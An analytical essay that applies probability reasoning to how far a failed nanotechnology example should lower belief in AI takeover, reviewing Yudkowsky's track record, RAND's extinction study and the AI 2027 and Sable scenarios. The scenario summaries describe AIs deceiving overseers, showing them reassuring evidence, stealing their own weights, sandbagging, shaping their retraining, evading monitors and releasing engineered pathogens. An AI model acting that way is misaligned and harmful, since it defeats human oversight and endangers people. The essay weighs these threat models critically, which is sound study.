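Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The overall chance of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion. The one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all checked as carefully as the top journals. They also describe an accelerator that ran for five years before anyone noticed a significant gap in its safety argument.

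The formula works for any claim that rests on an argument. Suppose a reader is 90 percent confident that titotal's argument is sound. If it is, she thinks nanotechnology has a 5 percent chance of working as a route, and if it isn't, she would go back to 50 percent. Her credence that nanotechnology would work should then be 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.095, almost double the 5 percent. This is one way to arrive at the 10 percent used earlier, which left the capability claim at 0.784. She has reason to leave some room for error, since the 2026 experiments on silicon overturned one of titotal's findings.

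As Ord and colleagues point out, allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed lowers very high estimates just as it raises very low ones. This is a problem for the sister who was 99.9 percent sure that another route would work. She presumably has an argument for this, perhaps that a superintelligence would have a vast number of options. If there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and she would put *q* at 0.5 without it, then *q* is about 0.974. Her confidence now falls by 1.3 points when the example fails, 26 times as much as before. That is still a small change, but anyone who claims that the failure changed *nothing* needs to be almost certain of their reasoning about the other routes.

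The failure may also cast doubt on the general argument for the capability claim. Suppose someone gives the claim a 95 percent chance if that argument is sound and 50 percent if it isn't. If their confidence in the argument drops from 80 to 70 percent, their confidence in the claim drops from 86 to 81.5 percent. Someone who gives the claim only 60 percent if the argument is sound would lose 1 point from the same drop, because 60 percent is already close to the 50 percent they would give it if the argument were unsound.

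How much confidence he should lose in the argument depends on where the mistake was. Ord and colleagues distinguish an argument's background theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculations. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. In the nanotechnology case, a wrong figure for the energy of one bond would be a mistake in calculation, and forgetting that two loaded tips can fuse would be a mistake in the model. Neither would affect an argument about viruses or robots. But if the mistake was assuming that enough intelligence can replace years of experiments, it is in the background theory, and many other routes to catastrophe depend on that assumption.

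A second argument can limit how much confidence should fall when the first proves flawed, provided that it doesn't share the mistake. If two independent arguments each have a 20 percent chance of being flawed, there is only a 4 percent chance that both are. One analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, combined two arguments in this way. The first was that tiny black holes would evaporate. The second was that even if they didn't, they couldn't be dangerous to the Earth, because stars have survived billions of years of similar collisions.

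The case for a slow takeover through factories and robots that people build can support the capability claim in the same way, since it doesn't require an AI to invent anything quickly. Scenarios involving engineered viruses or repurposed algae give the claim less support, because they may well share the debunked scenario's mistake.

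## What the failure says about the people who made the argument

Most people who heard the nanotechnology story had no way to check it. They trusted Yudkowsky about the chemistry, and many of them also trust him on questions unrelated to chemistry, such as how hard it is to give an AI safe goals. The story's failure could therefore lower their confidence in AI catastrophe even if it had no bearing on what a superintelligence could do. The effect would be larger for people who relied more on him than on his arguments.

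### When an author's reliability matters

Yudkowsky addressed this question himself in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks and give no reasons. A sensible listener believes the geologist and doubts the boy. But if both then present equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, the geologist is at most slightly more credible.

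Yudkowsky explains this with a sprinkler that runs for 10 percent of the night. While it runs, there is a 90 percent chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9 percent. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should put it at 90, and learning that it is night won't change that. The sprinkler "screens off" the time of day. An argument can screen off an expert in the same way, because an expert's belief is a sign of truth only insofar as good arguments led to it. For someone who knows the whole argument,

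P(claim | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

Yudkowsky admitted that this is never completely true in practice. A leading expert is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and judging a step in an argument can take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. The economist Robin Hanson added in the comments that people rarely publish a full case, and that the arguments they give are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky also made an exception for global warming, writing that so many observations bear on it that people who try to check them for themselves will do even worse than people who try to decide which authority to trust.

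Nanotechnology is more like global warming than like the geologist's rocks, because nearly everyone has to rely on other people's word about it. That applies to titotal's rebuttal as well as to the original story. Even titotal had to ask Moriarty what had gone wrong in the laboratory.

Other parts of Yudkowsky's case are easier to check. For example, he argues that an AI might behave well only because it has noticed it is being tested. A reader can think through that argument without knowing any chemistry or anything about Yudkowsky. Once they have, his error about diamond gives them much less reason to doubt it.

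### How a claim changes trust in its source

People believe a claim more when they trust its source, but what the source says also affects how much they trust it. In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a model that covers both effects. In its simplest form, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one might as well be flipping a coin. If *r* is the listener's trust in the source and *h* is how likely the claim seemed beforehand, the listener's trust after hearing it is

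rh / (rh + (1 − r)/2)

Suppose a man thinks a colleague is 80 percent likely to be reliable. She tells him the office will be closed tomorrow, which he had thought only 20 percent likely. His trust in her should fall to 0.16 / 0.26, or about 62 percent, and his confidence that the office will be closed should rise to about 69 percent. If she had told him something he already thought more likely than not, his trust in her would have risen.

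*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people reason like this. In one experiment, 99 people rated claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, on a scale from 0 to 10. They found the claims about 1.8 points more convincing when they came from a reliable source, such as a clinical nurse, and 0.7 points less convincing when they came from an unreliable one, such as a drug addict. In another experiment, 131 people rated sources about 1.1 points less reliable after reading an unexpected claim from them. When the team repeated that experiment with a different group, the drop was much smaller and statistically inconclusive.

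In a further experiment, closer to Yudkowsky's case, just over 400 people rated how convincing they found a neutral claim, such as a nurse's statement that a new medicine can prevent heart attacks and strokes. Some had first read the same nurse giving ordinary advice about coughs, and others had read him recommending valium. People who had first read something odd found the later claim about 0.6 points less convincing than the others did, although nobody had asked them to think about the source's reliability.

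The participants had no proof that the odd claims were false. By the same process, someone who finds the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" ridiculous may start to doubt everything else Yudkowsky says about AI before anyone has checked the chemistry.

Bovens and Hartmann's model treats an unreliable source as a coin flip, which is no evidence either way, so it doesn't justify the participants who became less convinced of a claim after hearing it from a drug addict. A later model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, includes sources that are wrong more often than chance. A used-car dealer may be such a source, because he has a reason to recommend the worse car. But Yudkowsky's mistake about nanotechnology is no reason to be more confident that AI is safe than if he had never written about it.

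### A worked case

Suppose a woman is 70 percent confident that Yudkowsky is a reliable guide to advanced technology. She thinks that a reliable author's showcase example would fail 10 percent of the time and an unreliable author's 50 percent of the time. After reading titotal's post, she accepts that the example fails. Her trust should fall to

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.07 / 0.22 ≈ 0.32

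Yudkowsky also says that nobody knows how to give an AI the goals its makers intend. She hasn't studied the arguments for this, so she would be 90 percent confident in it if she knew he was reliable and 30 percent confident if she knew he wasn't. Before the example failed, her confidence was 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. Now it should be 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.68 × 0.3, or about 0.49. The discovery about diamond surfaces should therefore lower her confidence in this claim about AI goals by about 23 percentage points.

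Her brother has worked through the arguments about AI goals himself. He would be 75 percent confident in the claim if he knew Yudkowsky was reliable, and 65 percent if he knew Yudkowsky wasn't. He also starts at 72 percent and loses as much trust in Yudkowsky as she does, but his confidence in the claim falls only to 68 percent.

The result also depends on how often the woman expects a reliable author's example to fail. If she expects 40 percent of reliable authors' examples to fail and 60 percent of unreliable authors' examples, her trust falls only to 61 percent and her confidence in the claim about goals to 67 percent. Her original figure of 10 percent seems too strict for speculation about future technology, but 40 percent seems lenient for an example its author called a lower bound.

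### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

One failed example is a small sample, so it makes sense to look at Yudkowsky's other predictions. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argues that people should not defer to him more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time thinking about AI risk.

Garfinkel's first piece of evidence is the 1999 forecast that titotal also mentions. Yudkowsky, then about 20, guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it, and hoped that superintelligence would come first. Garfinkel understands that this was a large part of why the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded. According to *Is Rushing Friendly AI Our Best Hope of Preventing Grey Goo*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made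 similar arguments for AI as a defense.

The 1999 essay contains the central idea of the later scenario. Yudkowsky wrote that 100 kilobytes of information brought from the future by a time machine could specify a protein that would build a device giving humanity nanotechnology overnight. In "AGI Ruin", the information comes from a superintelligence instead.

In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute estimated that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, though it called this a guess that depended heavily on funding. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and building an AI that could rewrite its own code. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better.

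Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they still had important gaps. He also criticizes Yudkowsky's use of "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Finally, he complains that Yudkowsky does not seem to have taken any of this into account.

Only the forecasts from 1999 and 2001 are clear failures. The other examples count as failures only if you side with Garfinkel in debates that were still going on, and one commenter thought Yudkowsky had been right in most of them.

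Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression. Searching through 20 years of someone's writing and finding half a dozen mistakes barely distinguishes a reliable author from an unreliable one, because almost anyone who published that much would have made as many. Most of the mistakes lean toward something dramatic happening soon, which is stronger evidence than their number. But Garfinkel chose them to illustrate that tendency, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks.

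After a long argument in the comments, he explained what he would do differently. He would either defend his conclusion about deference properly or drop it, and present the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He would say that he had found the examples by reading old papers and mailing lists and later picking the ones that came to mind. He would also add caveats to the example about coherence arguments or leave it out.

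He still believed the record suggested a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also rejected the idea that the first person to take a possibility seriously must be the best judge of how likely it is, because people can be early by being too confident before the evidence is in.

### Replies to Garfinkel

One commenter replied that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record. The commenter argued that people who never make big claims about a new subject have no embarrassing forecasts to answer for, but that most of them would have said plenty of foolish things in Yudkowsky's position. The commenter also said that effective altruists had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and found this more compelling than anything in Garfinkel's list. Another commenter considered Yudkowsky overconfident but thought he had been about the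 best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between 2004 and 2014.

Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually innovative thinker without deserving unusual trust about probabilities. This seems right. Someone who first identifies a risk deserves credit for that even if they overestimate its probability, but other people should not base their plans on those estimates.

The first commenter's solution was to correct the figures. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure of a few key claims, and other researchers give them 10 percent. Someone who thinks he is twice as confident as he should be can halve his figure to 45 percent. Giving this 30 percent of the weight and the other researchers 70 percent produces

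0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

This is about double what they would have believed if they had ignored him. A similar correction to the nanotechnology story would mean reading "lower bound" as "something that might well be possible", which is close to what Kokotajlo defended.

Nobody knows the right correction, and it can matter a great deal. Another participant pointed out that preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a difference in only one case in 10,000 if AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, but in half of cases if the figure is 50 percent. (The participant had heard the 99.99 percent figure secondhand, and others guessed that Yudkowsky's real view was nearer 95.) Someone deciding what to fund therefore needs to know how likely catastrophe is, as well as which ideas to take seriously.

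Other people objected to bringing up 1999 at all. One compared it to criticizing someone's high school essays and recalled believing at that age that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Garfinkel replied that very few people that age conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organization to deal with it. Yudkowsky's website tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In a later essay he quoted his 1999 prediction of "nanowar" before 2015 and said it had at least been wrong in a way he could notice.

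Yudkowsky's youth at the time is a good reason to disregard the date he gave, but a weaker excuse for the idea that the right protein could lead to nanotechnology almost overnight, because he was still using that idea in his forties.

### The dispute about proteins

A few weeks after the post on diamondoid bacteria, titotal published *Why Yudkowsky Is Wrong about Covalently Bonded Equivalents* (2023), which accused Yudkowsky of having misdescribed basic chemistry for more than 15 years. Yudkowsky had repeatedly written that van der Waals forces, rather than covalent bonds, hold proteins together. He compares van der Waals forces to static cling. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are far stronger. In the question period after his TED talk, he spoke of building "covalently bonded equivalents of biology". The contrast between the two helped him argue that an AI could build machines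 much tougher than living cells.

But proteins are full of covalent bonds, as titotal pointed out. A protein is a long chain in which every link is covalent. The chain folds up, and a mixture of forces keeps it folded, including hydrogen bonds, van der Waals forces and sometimes more covalent bonds.

Yudkowsky said in his defense that he had been simplifying for a general audience. He wanted people to understand that a tiny machine built more like diamond could easily rip a cell apart, and he thought a fuller account of protein structure wouldn't help them understand this. He doubted that titotal could write an accurate version that worked for ordinary readers. Titotal replied with a two-sentence version that described proteins as folded chains pinned in place by various forces, "some of which are weak."

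A critic made the opposite accusation in *But… your post was quite inaccurate and strawmanned people extensively?*, arguing that Yudkowsky obviously meant structures whose folds are held in place mostly by covalent bonds, and that titotal should have known it. Among commenters with a background in chemistry, some said they had understood what Yudkowsky meant, and others thought he had worded it badly.

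Taken literally, several of Yudkowsky's statements were false, and he could have corrected them with a few extra words. Still, a careless phrase is only weak evidence that someone misunderstands a subject. A more serious objection concerns his explanation of why animals don't have diamond bones. He said natural selection can reach a design only through a series of small changes that each bring an advantage, whereas an engineer can change many things at once.

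*Re: Yudkowsky on Biological Materials* gives a different explanation. Growing diamond requires highly reactive ingredients, which can only be produced in extreme conditions that nothing microscopic can contain. The calcium phosphate in bones forms from ions that dissolve in water, so proteins can carry them. If this explanation is correct, Yudkowsky blamed evolution for a limit that comes from chemistry, and microscopic machines building copies of themselves out of diamond would face the same limit. The 2026 experiments fit this explanation, since both teams used large equipment to keep their samples in a vacuum near absolute zero, but they don't show that a smaller method is impossible.

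This would be much the same mistake as in the original scenario, where Yudkowsky paid more attention to what diamondoid machines could do than to how anyone would make the first one. The two mistakes are therefore not independent. If they were, the second would reduce the woman's trust in the worked case from 32 percent to about 9. But once she knows that Yudkowsky tends to underestimate how hard it is to make things at this scale, another example shouldn't surprise her much. It gives her more reason to doubt him about nanotechnology, but only a little more to doubt him about how developers train AI.

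### The skeptics' records

People who stop trusting Yudkowsky usually trust someone else instead, and his critics have made mistakes too. In the 2008 debate, Hanson praised Cyc, an AI project that Garfinkel describes as a clear dead end.

In 2023 titotal dismissed a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, calling her assumptions "incredibly optimistic about AI arrival". (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) The forecast still has ten years to run, but after the progress of the last three years, 15 percent looks too low.

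In July 2024, titotal posted a longer forecast in *titotal's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts, partly "for future vindication". Titotal predicted that GPT-5 would impress people in the field but would still make things up and would not be AGI. This was about right when OpenAI released the model in 2025. But titotal also thought that progress was slowing, and expected wide agreement within a decade that it had stalled. Titotal predicted that generative AI would be much less transformative over that time than the internet or social media had been, and that both the people who feared AI and those who wanted to speed it up would look silly. There are nearly eight years left, but so far AI has kept improving very quickly. One reader asked for numerical predictions about company revenues and benchmark scores, which would have made the forecast easier to judge.

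This doesn't mean titotal was wrong about diamond. Titotal seems better at finding errors in technical work than at predicting how fast AI will improve. Kokotajlo and a colleague later awarded titotal $500 for pointing out mistakes in their model of AI progress, although they rejected the broader criticism. Readers should therefore trust the original investigation's account of the failed experiments more than its short passage about superintelligence.

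Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament, held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, answered questions about threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent for the AI experts.

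Forecasters in the tournament also predicted when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. According to the institute's review that year, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had a public bet on nearly the same question, to which Yudkowsky had given a chance of at least 16 percent and Christiano 8 percent.

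By Bayes' rule, the result favors Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by 2 to 1 and over the superforecasters' by about 7 to 1. This is decent evidence that he was better at judging how quickly AI would improve, though it comes from a single question and even he may have thought gold was unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence could build nanomachines. The superforecasters were not necessarily as wrong about extinction, but anyone who cites their low estimates as a corrective to Yudkowsky's should know that they badly underestimated AI on this question.

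### How much depends on Yudkowsky

Garfinkel regards Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing and popularizing concern about AI risk. He also worries about "deference cascades", in which people adopt Yudkowsky's views from others who adopted them from him. He points to Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", which treated humanity's destruction by AI as almost certain. It contained few new arguments but caused a great stir, which Garfinkel takes as a sign that people were reacting to Yudkowsky's confidence itself. A newcomer who loses trust in Yudkowsky should therefore also give less weight to people who got their opinions from him.

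Many other researchers are worried for reasons that don't depend on trusting him. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Both had worked in the field for decades and became much more concerned after seeing what recent language models could do. Some of the arguments they use go back to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but they could judge those arguments for themselves.

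Garfinkel's view shows that someone can be very concerned about AI without trusting Yudkowsky. He rejects several of Yudkowsky's arguments and finds Yudkowsky's confidence unjustified. Yet in the same post he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single-digit percentages. He called that extremely high, and thought it plausible that the danger deserves more attention than any other threat to humanity's survival.

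## What later scenarios and newer AI systems add

Two detailed takeover stories appeared in 2025, and neither begins with nanotechnology. Kokotajlo, who had argued with titotal about a million superintelligences, helped write one, and Yudkowsky helped write the other. If an AI could plausibly win in either story, the capability claim has support that doesn't depend on diamondoid bacteria. But the new stories could still repeat the old mistake that matters most here, which is assuming that an AI could invent things without years of experiments.

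### Takeover by lobbying

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain that uses AI to speed up its AI research. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 has developed goals its makers didn't intend. Researchers find signs of this, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using the system. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain.

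Agent-5 gains power mainly through office politics and lobbying. It gives officials excellent advice, develops profitable products and makes sure the committee sees reassuring evidence. The authors chose not to assume that a superintelligence can talk anyone into anything. They think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument to Beijing about the United States. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and people build them, following instructions from phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. The two AIs then agree on a joint successor, and their governments welcome the agreement as a peace deal. In mid-2030, the successor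 releases a dozen biological weapons that silently infect people, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

In the scenario, humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control comes in December 2027, about two and a half years before the AI starts killing people. The AI has largely taken over before it needs a new weapon. This fits what Kokotajlo told titotal in 2023, that he had never assumed AIs would invent nanotechnology first.

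The story does need very fast engineering. Agent-5 promises advanced weapons within months, and the robot economy doubles in about a year or less, while today's world economy takes about 20 years to double. The authors point out that countries quickly converted car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War, and that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. The second comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a car factory doesn't make the presses, robots and steel that another car factory would need. Still, robots and factories already exist, and in the story thousands of people openly help build and test them. If the robot economy took five years to double, people would have longer to notice that something was wrong, but the people who command the army would still trust Agent-5.

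The biological weapons are closer to Yudkowsky's original scenario. A disease that infects almost everyone unnoticed and then kills within hours on a signal resembles his diamondoid bacteria, which strike on a timer, and nobody has built either. But by 2030 the AI in the story runs the factories and the drones, so it could still succeed if the weapon worked badly.

Much depends on whether people would go on trusting Agent-5. *AI 2027* has a second ending, in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, ask them the same questions separately, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the system down. An AI that beats every human at AI research can therefore still lose in this scenario if two committee members change their votes. The story supports the claim that an AI could take over if people first gave it enough power,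 but it doesn't show how likely they are to do so.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues call the scenario their best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy, though they aren't attached to its details and offered prizes for the best alternatives. Like Arbital, they compare predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting a much stronger chess player's moves. But they thought the project would lose much of its value if they said only that the AI would find a way. Being specific also made the scenario easier to criticize.

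### Titotal on the timeline

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) is about when the takeover would happen and hardly discusses how. It examines AI 2027's forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

The forecast started from work by METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, judged by how long it takes a human. The authors took 15 minutes as the current length for an 80 percent success rate and assumed that it would keep doubling. Each forecaster gave about 40 percent of the probability to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The number of months needed for *n* doublings is then

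4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

However large *n* gets, this never reaches 45. On this curve, AI can therefore handle tasks of unlimited length in under four years, whatever it can do today. One reader changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's single most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. (The median moved to 2035.)

Titotal found little to justify the curve. One argument for it was that companies now release models sooner after training them. Titotal showed that this would mean real progress was slower than it looked, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to remove the argument. Lifland also revised the model and stopped treating the 10 percent as a fixed number, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

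The AI 2027 authors replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one they knew of, and that publishing it let people like titotal find its flaws. *The practical value of flawed models*, whose writer had already given the curve a probability of about zero, praised the critique. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also welcomed it, but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. In November 2025 the AI 2027 authors added a note to the scenario saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive, and that 2027 had been their single most likely year but their median estimates had been somewhat later.

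A mistake about the date barely weakens the capability claim, because Agent-5 could still start its lobbying later if superhuman coders didn't arrive until 2035. The extra years would matter more for the catastrophe claim, because people could use them to prepare. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so early dates look less far-fetched than they did when titotal wrote, but the curve is no better justified.

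### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares devote one of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) to a story about an AI called Sable. In the plot, as SuperSummary's study guide describes it, a company called Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to solve mathematical problems. Sable uses much of the time to improve its own thinking, and plants habits of thought that Galvanic's next round of training will reinforce. Once businesses are using it, it steals a copy of itself. It raises money through theft, scams and honest remote work, and finds ways into biology laboratories. Then it builds a specialized version of itself to design a virus.

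The virus feels like a mild cold, but about a month later it causes 12 types of cancer. Existing drugs are scarce and treat only eight of them. Patients need personalized cures, and a chip running Sable's smaller version takes an hour to work out each one, so Sable can choose whom to save. This avoids Yudkowsky's own objection to pandemic scenarios, because Sable can keep the workers it still needs. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and opposition to automation disappears because so many jobs are empty. Robots replace the dead, and then the cancers return.

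Nanotechnology appears only near the end. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable works out how its own mind functions and makes itself superintelligent. It then needs about a week of experiments to build artificial ribosomes, which lead to self-copying machines as strong as diamond that may double every hour. These closely resemble the machines in "AGI Ruin", but Sable has nearly won by the time it builds them. Even without them, a shrinking human population would still share the planet with robots that Sable controls.

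In this account, Sable can experiment so quickly because molecules have only tiny distances to move. That doesn't answer titotal's objection, because Moriarty's group was held up by damaged tips and blurry images, not by waiting for atoms to move.

The virus has a similar weakness. It has to spread as easily as a cold, cause a dozen cancers on schedule, and respond to treatments that only Sable can supply in quantity. It also has to be severe enough that people need Sable's help, while leaving people alive to run the power stations. Viruses that cause cancer already exist, so Sable has more to work from than anyone building diamondoid machines. But Sable seems to get a very complicated organism right within months, with little sign of failed attempts.

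At the end of the story, Yudkowsky and Soares say they are predicting only its outcome, not these details. They compare humanity to someone playing the chess program Stockfish, who can't foresee its moves but can foresee losing. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, explains that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They think it entirely plausible that Galvanic could simply tell Sable to improve itself, and that the story could jump straight to superintelligence. They mention the morning in August 1945 when the world learned of the atomic bomb. That was a sudden leap for the public, but the bomb's makers had spent years on it and needed enormous factories.

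*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* concedes that the technologies in the final chapter are speculative, but says it is easier to predict that a superintelligence's technology would come close to the limits of physics. Even if that is right about where the technology would end up, it doesn't address Titotal's doubt about how long it would take to get there.

Critics mostly attacked the use of fiction as evidence. Barnett and colleagues complained that nearly every chapter is or opens with a story, when a book with that title should be full of evidence. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* described the argument as urgent but not well developed. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier noted that some prominent bloggers recommend the book despite disagreeing with parts of it, and replied that "Details matter". None of these objections tests the virus the way titotal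 tested diamondoid bacteria.

Some of the story's assumptions are unnecessary. Sable has a humanlike long-term memory, reasons in numbers instead of words, and can spread one train of thought across hundreds of thousands of chips. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the group's 40-minute video retells the story with an AI more like a scaled-up version of current models, to show that a dangerous situation might not require a breakthrough in AI design. The video still includes a pandemic, so the biology is as hard as before.

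### What the stories share

The later scenarios are not fully independent of the first, because each relies somewhat on rapid invention. A reader might think there is a 50 percent chance that a superintelligence could largely replace years of experiments with thought. If it could, she gives Sable's route and the one in *AI 2027* a 60 percent chance each of working. If it couldn't, she gives Sable's route only 10 percent because of the virus, and the *AI 2027* route 30 percent because people would be doing much of the building.

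Overall, she gives Sable's route a 35 percent chance and the *AI 2027* route 45 percent. Then titotal's post persuades her to cut the chance of rapid invention from 50 percent to 25. Sable's route falls to 22.5 percent, a loss of more than a third, and the *AI 2027* route falls to 37.5 percent, a loss of a sixth. So the failure of the nanotechnology story should make her less confident in both routes, but she should keep most of her confidence in a takeover through politics and factories.

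In both stories the AI uses an engineered disease to kill people. The blogger Goedecke ranks a pathogen as the most plausible of the ways he lists that AI could cause extinction. Engineered disease may be replacing nanotechnology as the main example, so it deserves the same scrutiny.

### RAND's three routes

RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined this route and two others in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, who worked on the project with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try.

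They found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter.

The RAND team found extinction by disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought it was probably possible to design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected. The AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, while its own power supply was failing for lack of workers. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report, the team could not determine whether such an attack was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

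The scenario of heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, but factories can make much more powerful greenhouse gases that stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear what an AI would contribute.

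This route needs no new technology, so titotal's arguments about slow experiments don't apply to it. But it would be slow and hard to hide. Even if factories produced 10 megatons a year, 300 megatons would take 30 years, and the AI would have to evade international monitoring all that time.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these methods: the goal of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide its actions, and a way to keep running without human maintainers. Yudkowsky had also insisted on the last of these. A skeptical team working on different scenarios reached the same requirement, which is some evidence in his favor.

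RAND examined whether an AI could kill everyone, but the capability claim requires only that an AI could overpower humanity. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, makes this objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It notes that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the population. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted.

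The objection is sound, but the example leaves out the German army, which was already in the country. An AI would need something comparable before people had a reason to surrender. The group also complains that RAND didn't explain why a superintelligence would limit itself to three routes. A commenter replied that the group should have given its own concrete example. Another suggested that an AI could use drone swarms to spread a disease, and thought RAND had overestimated how much robots would need to improve first.

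RAND's findings leave the capability claim about as plausible as before. They make nuclear extinction less plausible, but a skeptical team could not dismiss two other routes to extinction, neither of which involves nanotechnology.

### Mathematics and hacking in 2026

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, AI in Context notes, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention. AI has since solved several famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so this ability is no longer fictional.

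This shows that AI can reason at a level few people expected so soon. It is weaker evidence that AI could overpower humanity, because AI might well have become excellent at mathematics even if it could never take over. Proving a theorem requires no new measurements of the world, and a computer can quickly check a sufficiently detailed proof.

Computer intrusion is more directly relevant to the takeover stories because Sable has to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and sabotage rival companies. Agent-5 has to undermine the systems that monitor it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the British government, reported that two models had compromised its hardest simulated company network.

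The result makes the hacking steps in both stories considerably more believable, though it doesn't show that a model could keep the access it gained. A real company might notice an intruder and cut it off. In the Sable story, even Sable can't reach military laboratories that have no outside connection.

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, expects AI to master hacking before it can produce biological weapons. This order may give people some warning. He thinks it could be good for biosafety, because governments will already have had to face hard questions about AI and security.

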